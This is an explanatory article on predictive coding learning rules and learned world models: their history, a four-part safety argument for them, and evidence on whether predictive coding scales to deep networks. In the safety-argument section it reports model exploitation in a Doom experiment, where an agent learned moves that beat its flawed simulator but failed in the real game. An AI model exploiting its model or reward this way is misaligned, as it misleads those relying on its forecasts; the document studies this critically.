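# Predictive coding and world-model architectures: whether they scale and whether they are safer

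## What are predictive coding and world models, and why might they be safer?

Predictive coding and world models are ideas from cognitive science that have become designs for artificial intelligence. Predictive coding began as a theory of how the brain processes sensory input. In AI, it is a way of training a neural network in which each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the prediction errors determine how each layer changes. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action, so that an agent can try actions in simulation before taking them. Both ideas treat prediction as central to intelligence, and people often discuss them together, but a system can use one without the other.

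The AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential for AI that is smart, scientific and safe, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. The safety claim has the least support of the three so far. LeCun left Meta in December 2025 to found a world-model company, AMI, which raised more than a billion dollars in 2026, according to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*.

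### Networks, training and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples.

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out those changes. The computer runs an example forward through the layers, compares the output with the right answer, and then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how much the loss L would change if each weight w changed slightly. Every weight then takes a small step, of size η, in the direction that lowers the loss:

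w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

In backpropagation, the change to any one weight depends on information from all the layers after it, as Innocenti explains in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025). The computer has to store the whole forward calculation until the error comes back, and the layers cannot update in parallel. Many researchers also doubt that a brain could work this way. Predictive coding replaces the long backward pass with local corrections between neighbouring layers.

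In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent has no right answers to copy. It repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. That total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

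A model-free agent learns which actions bring reward without learning an explicit model of the environment. A model-based agent also learns what its actions lead to, and can use that knowledge to compare options it has never tried. LeCun's favourite example is a car taking a corner too fast. A self-driving system might need thousands of trials to learn that this is dangerous, whereas a human driver can work it out from a rough sense of physics. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, gives the full example.

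### From Craik to "World Models"

Accounts of world models usually start with Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which proposed that thought works by modelling. A person translates an outside event into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the world. Machines of the time already did something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations in the same way as the sea, though it looked nothing like it. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react in "a much fuller, safer, and more competent manner".

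The safety claim is as old as the idea, but Craik meant safer for the organism that has the model. Whether the model makes others safer is a separate question, since a predator can use a good model to catch its prey. Craik also saw that any working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere.

AI researchers first built world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about a simulated table of blocks. But handcrafted models could not cope with more realistic settings. According to Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s, declaring that the world is its own best model.

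Learning the model from experience offered a way round this. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, from around 1990, described Dyna, a family of agents that learn a world model as they act and practise on it between real steps. In one test, the agent had to cross a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. Sutton gave it 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for every real one. With 100, it generally found and followed the shortest route by its fourth trip. It improved far more slowly without simulated steps, because each early trip taught it only one more step of the route. In a second experiment, Sutton let three versions of Dyna learn a short route, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Two of them found the new route after about 800 steps. The third earned almost nothing more, even though it also had a world model and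 practised on it just as much.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard modelled the visual cortex as a hierarchy in which higher areas send down predictions of the activity below them, and lower areas send back up only what the predictions missed. After exposure to photographs of natural scenes, their simulated network reproduced the behaviour of some real visual neurons, which respond to a short bar but fall quiet when the bar gets longer. They proposed that these neurons signal prediction error, and that a long bar produces little error because long edges are common in natural scenes and the higher area predicts them well.

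Karl Friston extended this picture from perception to action. His free-energy principle concerns surprise, the negative log probability of a sensation under the organism's own model. An organism cannot measure surprise directly, but it can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. It can do this by revising its beliefs to fit its sensations or by acting to make its sensations fit its beliefs. Active inference refers to both the theory and the family of agents built on this principle. It complicates the safety argument because goals are represented as expectations, so what the agent predicts is harder to separate from what it pursues than in an agent with a separate reward.

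Much of the current AI work on world models builds on a 2018 paper. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) split an agent for a car-racing game into three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, a memory network predicted the next 32 numbers given the action, and a controller steered, accelerated and braked. The vision and memory networks had about 4.8 million weights in total and learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving. Only the controller, which had 867 weights, was trained using the game's score. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The average fell to 632 when the controller received no input from the memory network.

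### Three things that "cognitively inspired" can mean

All of this work is in some sense cognitively inspired, but that phrase can refer to a learning rule, a set of built-in assumptions about the world, or an architecture that separates prediction from choice. A system can have any one of these without the others.

AI researchers mostly use "predictive coding" to mean a learning rule. The deep networks in Innocenti's thesis sort inputs into classes, and they don't plan or act in an environment. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent does act, and it clearly separates prediction from choice, but its vision and memory networks learned by ordinary backpropagation rather than predictive coding. An evolutionary search (try many variants, keep the best) tuned its controller.

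A designer can also build assumptions into a world model, such as that objects persist or that scenes have causes at several scales. In the extreme case, the designer writes the whole simulator, as SHRDLU's designer did. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) compares hand-written models with learned ones. Hand-written models are transparent and executable but take a lot of manual work. Learned models are more flexible and scale better, but they are less explicit and less consistent over many steps.

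Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the rest. If predictive coding can train a hundred-layer classifier, that supports the learning rule but does not show that a planner will respect a limit on its actions. Most of the safety argument rests on the architecture, because a learning rule determines how the weights get their values but leaves open what the finished system will do with them.

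### Which "world model"?

The term "world model" is now used for much more than agents that predict the results of their actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a computer vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no accepted definition. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions and support decisions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may offer no control. Chatellier does not count OpenAI's video generator Sora as a world model, because its videos are fixed and cannot show what would have happened under a different action.

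Other researchers use "world model" for structure they hope to find inside language models, such as a representation of the board in a network that plays Othello. Quanta Magazine is sceptical, reporting that researchers tend to find separate rules of thumb instead. In one study, a language model gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan but did very badly when the researchers closed a random 1% of the streets.

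Papers that try to clarify the vocabulary define "explicit" and "implicit" world models differently. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) defines an explicit world model as a learned model that an agent can run forward step by step, and an implicit one as predictive structure within a larger network. In the paper on the DEVS formalism, explicit models are written by hand, and learned models count as implicit.

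Here, "world model" without a qualifier means a learned model of how an environment changes under an agent's actions, which the agent can use when it chooses actions or learns to choose them. The safety argument requires a model of this narrow kind. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way for robots, and excludes models that merely generate plausible video.

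### The safety argument

Supporters seldom set the argument out in full, but it comes down to four claims.

1. People can read the internal model, because it contains a description of the situation that they can decode and check.
2. People can forecast behaviour, by running the model on the agent's plan and looking at the result before anything happens.
3. The objective, meaning the cost or reward by which the agent ranks possible futures, sits in one place where people can set it and add limits.
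4. The system needs less data, so it makes fewer mistakes in the real world while it learns, and it can tell when its own predictions are unreliable.

All four are plausible, and Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments already give reasons for care with each.

The vision network could turn its compressed numbers back into a picture, so a person could see roughly what information the controller received. In a second experiment, with the shooting game Doom, these pictures sometimes showed the wrong number of monsters. The controller also used the memory network's internal state, which the pictures did not show.

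Forecasting had more serious problems. In the Doom experiment, the controller trained entirely inside the learned simulation, where it had to dodge fireballs. In early runs it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which does not work in the real game. This is model exploitation, in which an agent selects actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. With randomness in the simulation set very low, the controller survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in simulation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 achieved by random play. A forecast based on the model would have predicted near-perfect survival. More randomness made the simulation harder to exploit, and at the best setting the controller lasted 918 steps in simulation and 1,092 in the real game. Forecasts can fail this way because training pushes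 an agent towards exactly those situations where the model's mistakes work in its favour. The racing agent had no plan to inspect, because it reacted from moment to moment without simulating any futures.

In Oh's account, a separate objective lets people give a trained agent a new goal without making it relearn how its environment works. The racing agent fits this only in part. Its reward shaped only the controller's 867 weights, but those weights are not a statement of the goal, and anyone who wanted a more cautious driver would have to change the reward and retrain the controller. In the Doom experiment, the memory network had to predict the agent's death as well as the next frame, so some of what counted as success was already in the world model.

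Sutton's maze supports the part of the claim about data, on a tiny scale, though an agent that learns faster is also more capable, whatever its goal. The part about uncertainty is harder to support. The memory network predicted a range of possible next frames, but Ha and Schmidhuber set the amount of randomness themselves and found the best value by testing in the real game. They also noted that earlier methods with explicit estimates of uncertainty reduce model exploitation without fully solving it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks current AI systems generally cannot gauge how uncertain their own predictions are. She told the interviewer whose article 蒋 adapted that whether world models can fill this gap depends on how people build them.

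Even if all four claims held up for this type of system, they wouldn't show that a particular system is safe to deploy. To show that, engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument depends heavily on that use. A safety case for a warehouse robot might argue that the robot will not injure anyone on foot in a particular building, at a given speed and in given lighting. It would break that claim into smaller ones about the sensors, the world model, the planner and the emergency stop, and support each with test results or analysis. "The objective is separate" could be one of these smaller claims, and it would need a good deal of evidence.

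Sutton published learning curves, Ha and Schmidhuber published game scores, and Innocenti published theory and classification results. None of this work is, or was meant to be, a safety case, and no full safety case for a predictive coding network or a world-model agent has become a standard reference.

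## How does a predictive coding network learn?

A predictive coding network can have the same layers and weights as an ordinary one. Each unit holds a number called its activity. The previous layer determines each activity in an ordinary network, but only predicts it in a predictive coding network, where the activity can move away from the prediction during training.

The gap between the two is the prediction error. For layer k, with activities zₖ, weights Wₖ and the fixed curve f, it is

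εₖ = zₖ − Wₖ f(zₖ₋₁)

and the energy is half the sum of the squared errors across all layers:

E = ½ Σₖ ‖εₖ‖²

Training lowers this one quantity in two phases, first by moving the activities and then by changing the weights.

### Clamp, settle, update

To train the network on one example, the computer sets the first layer to the input and the last layer to the target, and holds both fixed ("clamps" them). Backpropagation clamps only the input and does not use the target until the forward pass is over.

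Next comes the settling phase. The weights stay fixed while the hidden activities take small steps, of size γ, that lower the energy:

Δzₖ = γ (−εₖ + f′(zₖ) · Wₖ₊₁ᵀ εₖ₊₁)

The first term pulls a layer towards what the previous layer predicts for it. The second pulls it towards values that better predict the next layer. Settling ends when the two pulls balance. Simulations usually start from an ordinary forward pass, which makes every error zero except the one at the output, and the error then spreads back from there. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weight update depends only on the resting point, so researchers can use any method that reaches it.

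Backpropagation keeps the activities from the forward pass and sends the error back once, with no settling phase. Settling takes many more steps. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 128 steps per update, and in most of their tasks the network stopped at around 60.

Finally, the weights change, with learning rate α:

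ΔWₖ = α εₖ f(zₖ₋₁)ᵀ

Each weight changes in proportion to the product of the error at the unit it feeds and the output of the unit it comes from. The rule is local because both numbers are available at the ends of the connection.

Backpropagation also multiplies an error by an activity. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) shows that once the network has settled, each layer's error equals the next layer's error passed back through the weights, as in backpropagation. But predictive coding applies this formula to the settled activities, while backpropagation uses those from the forward pass. If the network's output is already close to the target, settling barely changes the activities and the two rules agree. They also agree if the energy gives the output error very little weight and a higher learning rate compensates.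 On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, networks with two hidden layers of 600 units reached a validation error of 1.7% to 1.8% under both rules.

Whittington and Bogacz were drawn to this similarity because it suggested that a brain could do something like backpropagation with local changes alone. Later researchers have been more interested in how the two methods differ.

### A network with one hidden unit

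The smallest useful case has one input x, one hidden unit z and one output, and leaves out the curve f. With x = 1, a target y = 1, and weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the forward pass gives z = 0.5 and an output of 0.5. This is 0.5 too low, so the ordinary loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

With both ends clamped, the energy is

E = ½(z − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂z)² = ½(z − 0.5)² + ½(1 − z)²

With γ = 0.1, z moves from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.59, and each further step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.75. At 0.75, both errors are 0.25 and z stops changing.

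| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity z | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Error at the hidden unit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Error at the output | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Change in w₁ (hidden error × x) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Change in w₂ (output error × z) | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Quantity that the change lowers | loss, 0.125 | settled energy, 0.0625 |

The changes in the table must still be multiplied by the learning rate. But no learning rate can turn one column into the other, because backpropagation changes w₁ twice as much as w₂, while predictive coding changes w₁ only a third more than w₂.

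The settled energy is half the loss because the loss is divided by 1 + w₂², which is 2 here. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) derived the general result for linear networks, which lack the curve f: the settled energy is the ordinary loss divided by a factor that depends on the weights. This corrected an earlier claim that the loss equals the output layer's share of the energy, which is true only at the forward pass.

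The division also explains the ratio between the two changes. The network can lower the fraction by reducing the loss in the numerator or by increasing w₂ in the denominator. Of the 0.1875 change in w₂, 0.125 comes from reducing the loss and 0.0625 from increasing the denominator. Innocenti, who analysed the same kind of one-unit network, showed that this helps when both weights start near zero, where the loss is nearly flat and predictive coding escapes faster. However, the settled energy is also flatter than the loss around the solutions, and learning seems to slow down near them.

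### Why settling might reduce interference

The main benefit that supporters see in settling needs at least two outputs, because a network with one output can only move its answer up or down. Song and colleagues illustrate this benefit with the example of a bear.

A bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. It should lower its expectation of the sound but still expect the smell. Song and colleagues simulated this with a network of one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. They set every weight to 1, the targets to 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and the learning rate to 0.2.

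Backpropagation lowers both the weight to the sound output and the weight from the river to the hidden unit that sound and smell share. In a linear network, one update lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.64 and the expected smell from 1 to 0.8, although the smell prediction was already correct.

In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at two thirds. At that level it underpredicts the smell of salmon by one third, so the update strengthens the weight to the smell output. After the update, the predicted sound falls to 0.85 and the predicted smell only to 0.97. The step is smaller than backpropagation's, but it also changes the smell less relative to the sound. For every point the predicted sound falls, the predicted smell falls by 0.56 with backpropagation and 0.17 with predictive coding.

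The network's activities first move towards the pattern they should have after learning, and the weights then change to consolidate it. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration. A side effect of the weight update shows up as an error before the update happens, so the same update can compensate for it.

Target alignment measures interference as the cosine of the angle between the output error and the change that an update makes to the output. A value of 1 means the output moves straight towards the target. In the bear example, the first update has an alignment of 0.87 with backpropagation and 0.99 with predictive coding. In randomly generated linear networks of up to 25 layers, alignment fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under predictive coding.

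*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) explains why this happens in linear networks. Under backpropagation, the output error passes through a sum of matrices built from the later layers' weights, which stretch it more in some directions than in others. Letting the activities settle before updating the weights multiplies the error by the inverse of a sum of the same matrices. The two sums cancel exactly if the dot product of a layer's activities before and after settling is the same for every layer. In practice this dot product varies between layers, so some interference remains, as it does for the bear. The gain is largest in networks that are deep, narrow or already partly trained, because the stretching is worst there.

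This account covers only interference within a single association. Settling protects the smell of salmon because the target includes that smell, but settling has no information about anything the bear learned elsewhere. Song and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, and they expect the brain to have other mechanisms that protect older memories. Experiments are needed to show whether settling also helps a network remember earlier tasks.

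### The online and continual-learning experiments

Most of Song and colleagues' tests used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten categories. The networks had four layers with 32 units in each hidden layer. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rule and ran each of these experiments ten times.

In the online test, the weights changed after every image. Networks usually average the changes over a batch of images, and backpropagation depended heavily on this averaging, much more than predictive coding did. With a batch size of one, predictive coding reached a lower test error than backpropagation.

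For continual learning, the researchers split the ten categories into two tasks of five and made both tasks share the same five outputs. Training switched between the tasks every four weight updates, up to a total of 84. Predictive coding forgot less of the task it had left and relearned it faster when training returned to it. Its advantage was particularly large in a third test, lasting 3,000 passes through the data, in which the researchers reshuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs every 64 passes.

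These experiments are small, partly by design. Song and colleagues note that the best Fashion-MNIST networks of this type are much larger and exceed 95% accuracy whichever learning rule they use, which leaves no difference to measure. That is a fair reason to choose small networks, but it means the advantage appeared in networks with limited capacity. The memory test was also very short, with 84 updates on two tasks.

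Predictive coding also did better than backpropagation in their larger test, which trained a convolutional network on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. But to save time, they changed the weights at each of 16 settling steps, and gave backpropagation 16 updates per batch to match. The result therefore provides little evidence about the benefit of settling fully before changing the weights.

Follow-up results are mixed. Oliviers and colleagues again found faster learning, in linear networks with one and eight hidden layers and in small nonlinear networks that reconstruct images. Bogacz is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication. Oliviers and colleagues also found that standard predictive coding has no mechanism against interference between examples in the same batch, and that more settling steps do not always improve alignment. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning*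 (2026) used a harder digit test, in which classes arrive in sequence. Local energy-based networks fell to chance level on this test until they rehearsed examples they had generated themselves, which raised accuracy to 86.8%.

*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that, with suitable scaling, predictive coding's weight changes converge to those of backpropagation in networks much wider than they are deep. As the two converge, any advantage of predictive coding would disappear. Innocenti's thesis had already concluded that the proposed benefits "have not been consistently observed".

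Predictive coding has some support from neuroscience. Beumer (2025) argues in a master's thesis, *Credit Assignment in Cortex*, that recordings from the visual cortex of mice fit the family of learning rules that includes prospective configuration, and do not fit backpropagation. That would make predictive coding a better theory of the brain, but it wouldn't show whether engineers should use it.

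### What the trained network computes

A trained classifier has no target to clamp when it is in use, so its last layer can change too. The energy is a sum of squares, so it cannot go below zero. It reaches zero when every layer equals the prediction from the layer before it, which is what an ordinary forward pass computes.

In the worked example, removing the target leaves ½(z − 0.5)² + ½(o − z)², where o is the free output. This sum is zero when z and o are both 0.5, the values from the initial forward pass. Whittington and Bogacz showed that the same holds for layered networks in general. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a review of such models, describes the error units decaying to zero as the network reaches its answer. Researchers can therefore skip the settling and run the forward pass.

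A predictive coding network and an ordinary network with the same weights produce the same output for the same input. Song and colleagues relied on this to make their comparison fair. It also means an engineer could load the trained weights into ordinary software without changing the network's behaviour.

This matters for the first claim in the safety argument, that people can read the internal model. Nothing in the learning rule itself makes the network more readable. Someone inspecting the trained classifier finds the same kind of hidden activities as in any other network, plus error units that are all at zero. The two rules arrive at different weights, and one set might be easier to interpret, but somebody would have to measure that.

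### Networks that infer causes at run time

Generative predictive coding networks instead predict data, such as an image, from its hidden causes. The image is clamped but its causes are unknown, so the network has to settle to find them each time it runs. Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex was generative and learned without labels. *Predictive coding networks for temporal prediction* describes a version for inputs that change over time, in which "value neurons" hold the inferred causes and the network compares observations with predictions from above.

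The worked example also fits this reading. Let z be a hidden cause, 0.5 its expected value before the observation, and y = 1 the observation. The network's answer is now the settled value of z, 0.75, which is a compromise between the expected value and the observation. Both errors of 0.25 remain at run time. One measures how far the inferred cause is from its expected value, and the other measures how much of the observation the inferred cause leaves unexplained. Someone monitoring the network could use these errors to see where an input fits the model badly, which they could not do with the supervised network's error units.

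The generative form is also more flexible. Innocenti describes clamping any part of such a network and letting it fill in the rest, for instance to complete a partly hidden image or infer a label. Whittington and Bogacz tested a small case with two noisy, linearly related quantities. A network that assumed equal noise in both could predict either from the other with only slightly more error than the best method for that direction. Active inference agents also use this kind of inference to choose actions.

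The drawback is that the network must settle for every new input. A "cause" here is only a hidden variable that the network uses to predict its data. Training does not label z, and in a network with thousands of such variables, someone still has to work out what each one represents, if it represents anything a person would recognise.

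## Can predictive coding train large networks?

So far, researchers have used predictive coding to train medium-sized networks, and the most successful attempts have borrowed heavily from backpropagation. Networks with up to about seven layers are roughly as accurate when trained with predictive coding as with backpropagation. In deeper networks, the standard form of predictive coding fails, for reasons researchers now understand fairly well.

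### Accuracy falls with depth

Until recently, most groups tested predictive coding on small tasks of their own choosing and did not compare results. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced a common set of tests in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks Made Simple*. They trained image classifiers of several depths with standard predictive coding, four variants of it and backpropagation, and searched widely for good settings for each.

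The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images each network classified correctly. VGG networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, and the number in the name is the number of layers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal past a few layers and add it back.

| Network | Standard predictive coding | Best variant | Backpropagation |
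|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| VGG-7 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| VGG-9 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 93.2 |

Predictive coding became less accurate as networks got deeper, while backpropagation became more accurate. The difficulty of the images does not explain this, because the best predictive coding variant beat backpropagation on the 200 categories of Tiny ImageNet when the network had five layers, by 46.4% to 44.9% with the same loss function. On the same dataset with ResNet-18, the best variant reached 16.0% and backpropagation reached 58.0%.

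Predictive coding was also slower. One pass through Tiny ImageNet with VGG-7 took 55 seconds, against 8 for backpropagation on the same hardware.

### Why the early layers stop learning

The most direct cause is that the error signal shrinks at every layer it crosses. After the initial forward pass, the only error is at the output. In the worked example with one hidden unit, an output error of 0.5 and a step size γ of 0.1 moved the hidden activity by 0.05. Another hidden unit before it, connected by a weight of 1, would have moved by only 0.005 one step later. Goemaere and colleagues showed that the first signal to reach a layer k places back from the output is proportional to γᵏ.

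With γ = 0.1, the signal that first reaches the tenth layer back is one ten-billionth of the output error. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about eight digits, so adding a number that small to an activity near 1 changes nothing. More signal arrives in later steps, but slowly. In a simplified model that Goemaere and colleagues use for the start of settling, the tenth layer back has received about six millionths of the output error after 20 steps. If settling stops before a usable signal arrives, the early layers don't train at all. A usable signal may reach them only from examples with large output errors, such as hard or mislabelled images, in which case different layers learn from different parts of the data.

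Larger steps evened out the energy between layers but reduced accuracy when Pinchetti and colleagues tried them in a three-layer network. With a step size of γ = 1, the first and last hidden layers had similar energies, but accuracy was much worse than with γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.01, the first hidden layer had about a million times less energy than the last.

Settling also becomes ill-conditioned, meaning the energy is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Steps small enough not to overshoot in the steep directions make very slow progress in the flat ones. The usual measure is the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The worked example avoided the problem because it had only one hidden activity and therefore one curvature. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found that the condition number grows with a network's width, grows even more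 with its depth, and increases further during training. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, did not seem to help. Researchers often stop settling when the activities have almost stopped changing, but in an ill-conditioned network the activities may still be far from the resting point.

The third problem also affects backpropagation. Settling starts from a forward pass, and in a deep network the activity in that pass can vanish or explode. After 128 layers, activity that shrinks by 10% at each layer falls to about a millionth of its original size, while activity that grows by 10% at each layer becomes about 200,000 times larger. Ordinary networks prevent this by using skip connections and rescaling the activities at each layer. Predictive coding researchers had mostly avoided such rescaling, probably because it seems to conflict with letting the activities settle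 freely.

### μPC: a stable forward pass

μPC addresses the third problem. It takes a set of scaling rules from research on backpropagation and applies them to a predictive coding network with skip connections. The hidden layers' contributions are multiplied by 1/√(width × depth) and the output by 1/width, which keeps the activity at a steady size however large the network is.

With these rules, Innocenti and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to 128 layers. The deepest reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in 5 passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15. Learning rates that worked well for a small network also worked for a large one, so they could tune an 8-layer network and reuse its settings at 128 layers. This saves tuning work, because predictive coding needs one learning rate for the weights and another for the activities.

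However, Whittington and Bogacz also reached 98% on MNIST with two hidden layers. The 128-layer result shows that training stays stable at that depth, but not that the network uses all its layers. Goemaere and colleagues rebuilt the 128-layer network and tracked the error through one step at the start of training. More than 80 layers received no signal within the 128 settling steps. The scaling and skip connections let those layers pass the image on almost intact, so the network works like a fixed preprocessing stage followed by a trained network of about 40 layers. One training step cannot prove that the layers without a signal never learn, but they expect the problem to get worse as training reduces the output error.

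Innocenti and colleagues say that μPC does not fix the ill-conditioning. They considered a stable forward pass more important, and their results on these easy datasets support that choice.

### ePC: settling the errors instead of the activities

Goemaere and colleagues' method, ePC, keeps the same energy but adjusts the errors directly, whereas standard settling adjusts the activities and computes the errors from them. In ePC, each layer's activity is the prediction from the previous layer plus that layer's error. A change to any error therefore carries through to the output, and one backward sweep can compute the effect of every error on the output loss. The sweep uses automatic differentiation, the same technique that computes the changes in backpropagation. The signal is multiplied by the step size only once, rather than once per layer.

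Every set of errors corresponds to exactly one set of activities with the same energy, so ePC and the standard form have the same resting points. In a 20-layer linear network, ePC reached the resting point more than 100 times faster than the standard form. In nonlinear networks of the same depth, the standard form needed over 100,000 steps to settle properly.

ePC largely closed the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 92.17%, compared with 92.36% for backpropagation and 53.74% for the standard form (a figure from Pinchetti and colleagues, because the standard form was unstable in the new experiments). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it reached 68.5% against 69.9%. The gap was larger in a 20-layer fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, at 85.0% against 87.9%.

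ePC loses the locality that predictive coding was supposed to provide, because each layer now needs information from all the layers after it. Each settling step also includes a forward and a backward sweep, so on an ordinary computer ePC cannot take less compute than backpropagation.

Another problem with reading these results as a success for predictive coding is that, after a single settling step, ePC's weight changes are exactly those of backpropagation, apart from their overall size. The same is nearly true after many very small steps. Goemaere and colleagues deliberately kept their settings outside the range where the two methods coincide, but report that their experiments "consistently preferred hyperparameter configurations of approximate backpropagation". The 92.17% result is therefore weak evidence of how well a deep network would learn if it settled fully before every weight change.

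### Other ways to carry the error back

Several groups have tried to strengthen the signal without a full backward sweep. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) weights each layer's error by a "precision", the neuroscience term for how much the brain trusts a signal. When the error first reaches a layer, that layer's precision rises to 1/γ for one step, which cancels the shrinkage by γ. The precision then returns to normal so that settling stays stable.

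They also changed the weight update. Large errors near the output can pull the settled activities far from their values in the forward pass, which the trained network uses to make predictions. The new update therefore combines the settled activities with the predictions from before settling. Qi and colleagues concede that this makes the method less biologically plausible, because the network has to store those earlier predictions. With both changes, a 15-layer convolutional network came close to backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet. The energies of the layers were still very uneven, so the method did not fully correct the imbalance that motivated it.

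Skip connections carry the error back faster than the main path does, which lowers accuracy. A later version of *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, published in 2026, adds neurons to slow that error down. It reports accuracy on ResNets comparable to backpropagation's.

Meta-PCN, a 2026 method by Ha and colleagues, changes what settling minimises from the energy to a simplified measure of the size of the energy's gradient. This gradient is zero at a resting point. According to Goemaere and colleagues, Meta-PCN also assumes that each layer's prediction stays fixed during settling. An older variant of predictive coding made the same assumption and reproduced backpropagation exactly with suitable step sizes and timing.

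*Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) adds direct connections from the output back to the hidden layers. At every settling step, each connected layer receives the current output error through a fixed random matrix, and the strength of this signal does not depend on depth. The network has no forward skip connections, so it cannot carry the image around untrained layers as μPC can.

With 128 layers on MNIST, standard predictive coding scored 12.8%, close to guessing. The version with highways scored 95.8%, and backpropagation scored 95.0%. Weakening the highways in a 64-layer network returned accuracy to chance, which is good evidence that they were responsible for the improvement. But all three methods did better with 4 layers than with 128, so the experiment shows that the error reaches the early layers, not that extra depth helps. On Fashion-MNIST, the highway network's accuracy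 fell from 86.3% with 4 layers to 82.1% with 128. The highways also add a term to the energy, so the network generally settles at a different point from a standard predictive coding network.

*A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (Li, 2026) divided a 20-layer network into four chunks of five layers, settled the activities at the boundaries first and then filled in the rest. Standard predictive coding made more than trivial changes to only 4 of the 20 layers, or 5 with μPC-style scaling, while the new order did so in all 20. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.7% to 51.4%, slightly above backpropagation's 51.0%. All three scores are low for CIFAR-10 because the networks were fully connected and trained for only five passes through the data. The first stage has to send errors through five layers at a time, which makes the method less local.

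### Very wide networks and the return to backpropagation

The most important theoretical result so far concerns what a predictive coding network learns if settling does finish. In their 2026 work on infinite width and depth, Innocenti and colleagues first asked which scalings keep a network's activities and outputs at a steady size as it grows, while its hidden features keep changing during training. Within the family of scalings they studied, exactly the same ones work for predictive coding and backpropagation. The default scaling in common software is not one of them, and it makes a predictive coding network's outputs explode as width increases.

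Under any of the scalings that work, predictive coding turns into backpropagation as the network gets wider. The argument starts from the factor s that separates the settled energy of a linear network from the ordinary loss, which was 2 in the worked example. With many units per layer, a stable scaling has to make each connection's contribution small. For a network with one hidden layer, s then exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/width. In a residual network, one with skip connections, the contributions of the layers add up, and the excess is proportional to depth/width. As s approaches 1, the settled energy becomes the loss, and the gradients g (the directions and sizes of the weight changes) converge:

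‖g(predictive coding) − g(backpropagation)‖ / ‖g(backpropagation)‖ = O(depth/width)

The O means that the relative difference shrinks at least in proportion to the ratio of depth to width. The constant is unspecified, so a network 100 times wider than it is deep may differ by more than 1%. μPC's deepest networks had 128 layers of 512 units, a ratio of a quarter, so the result doesn't show that they are equivalent to backpropagation.

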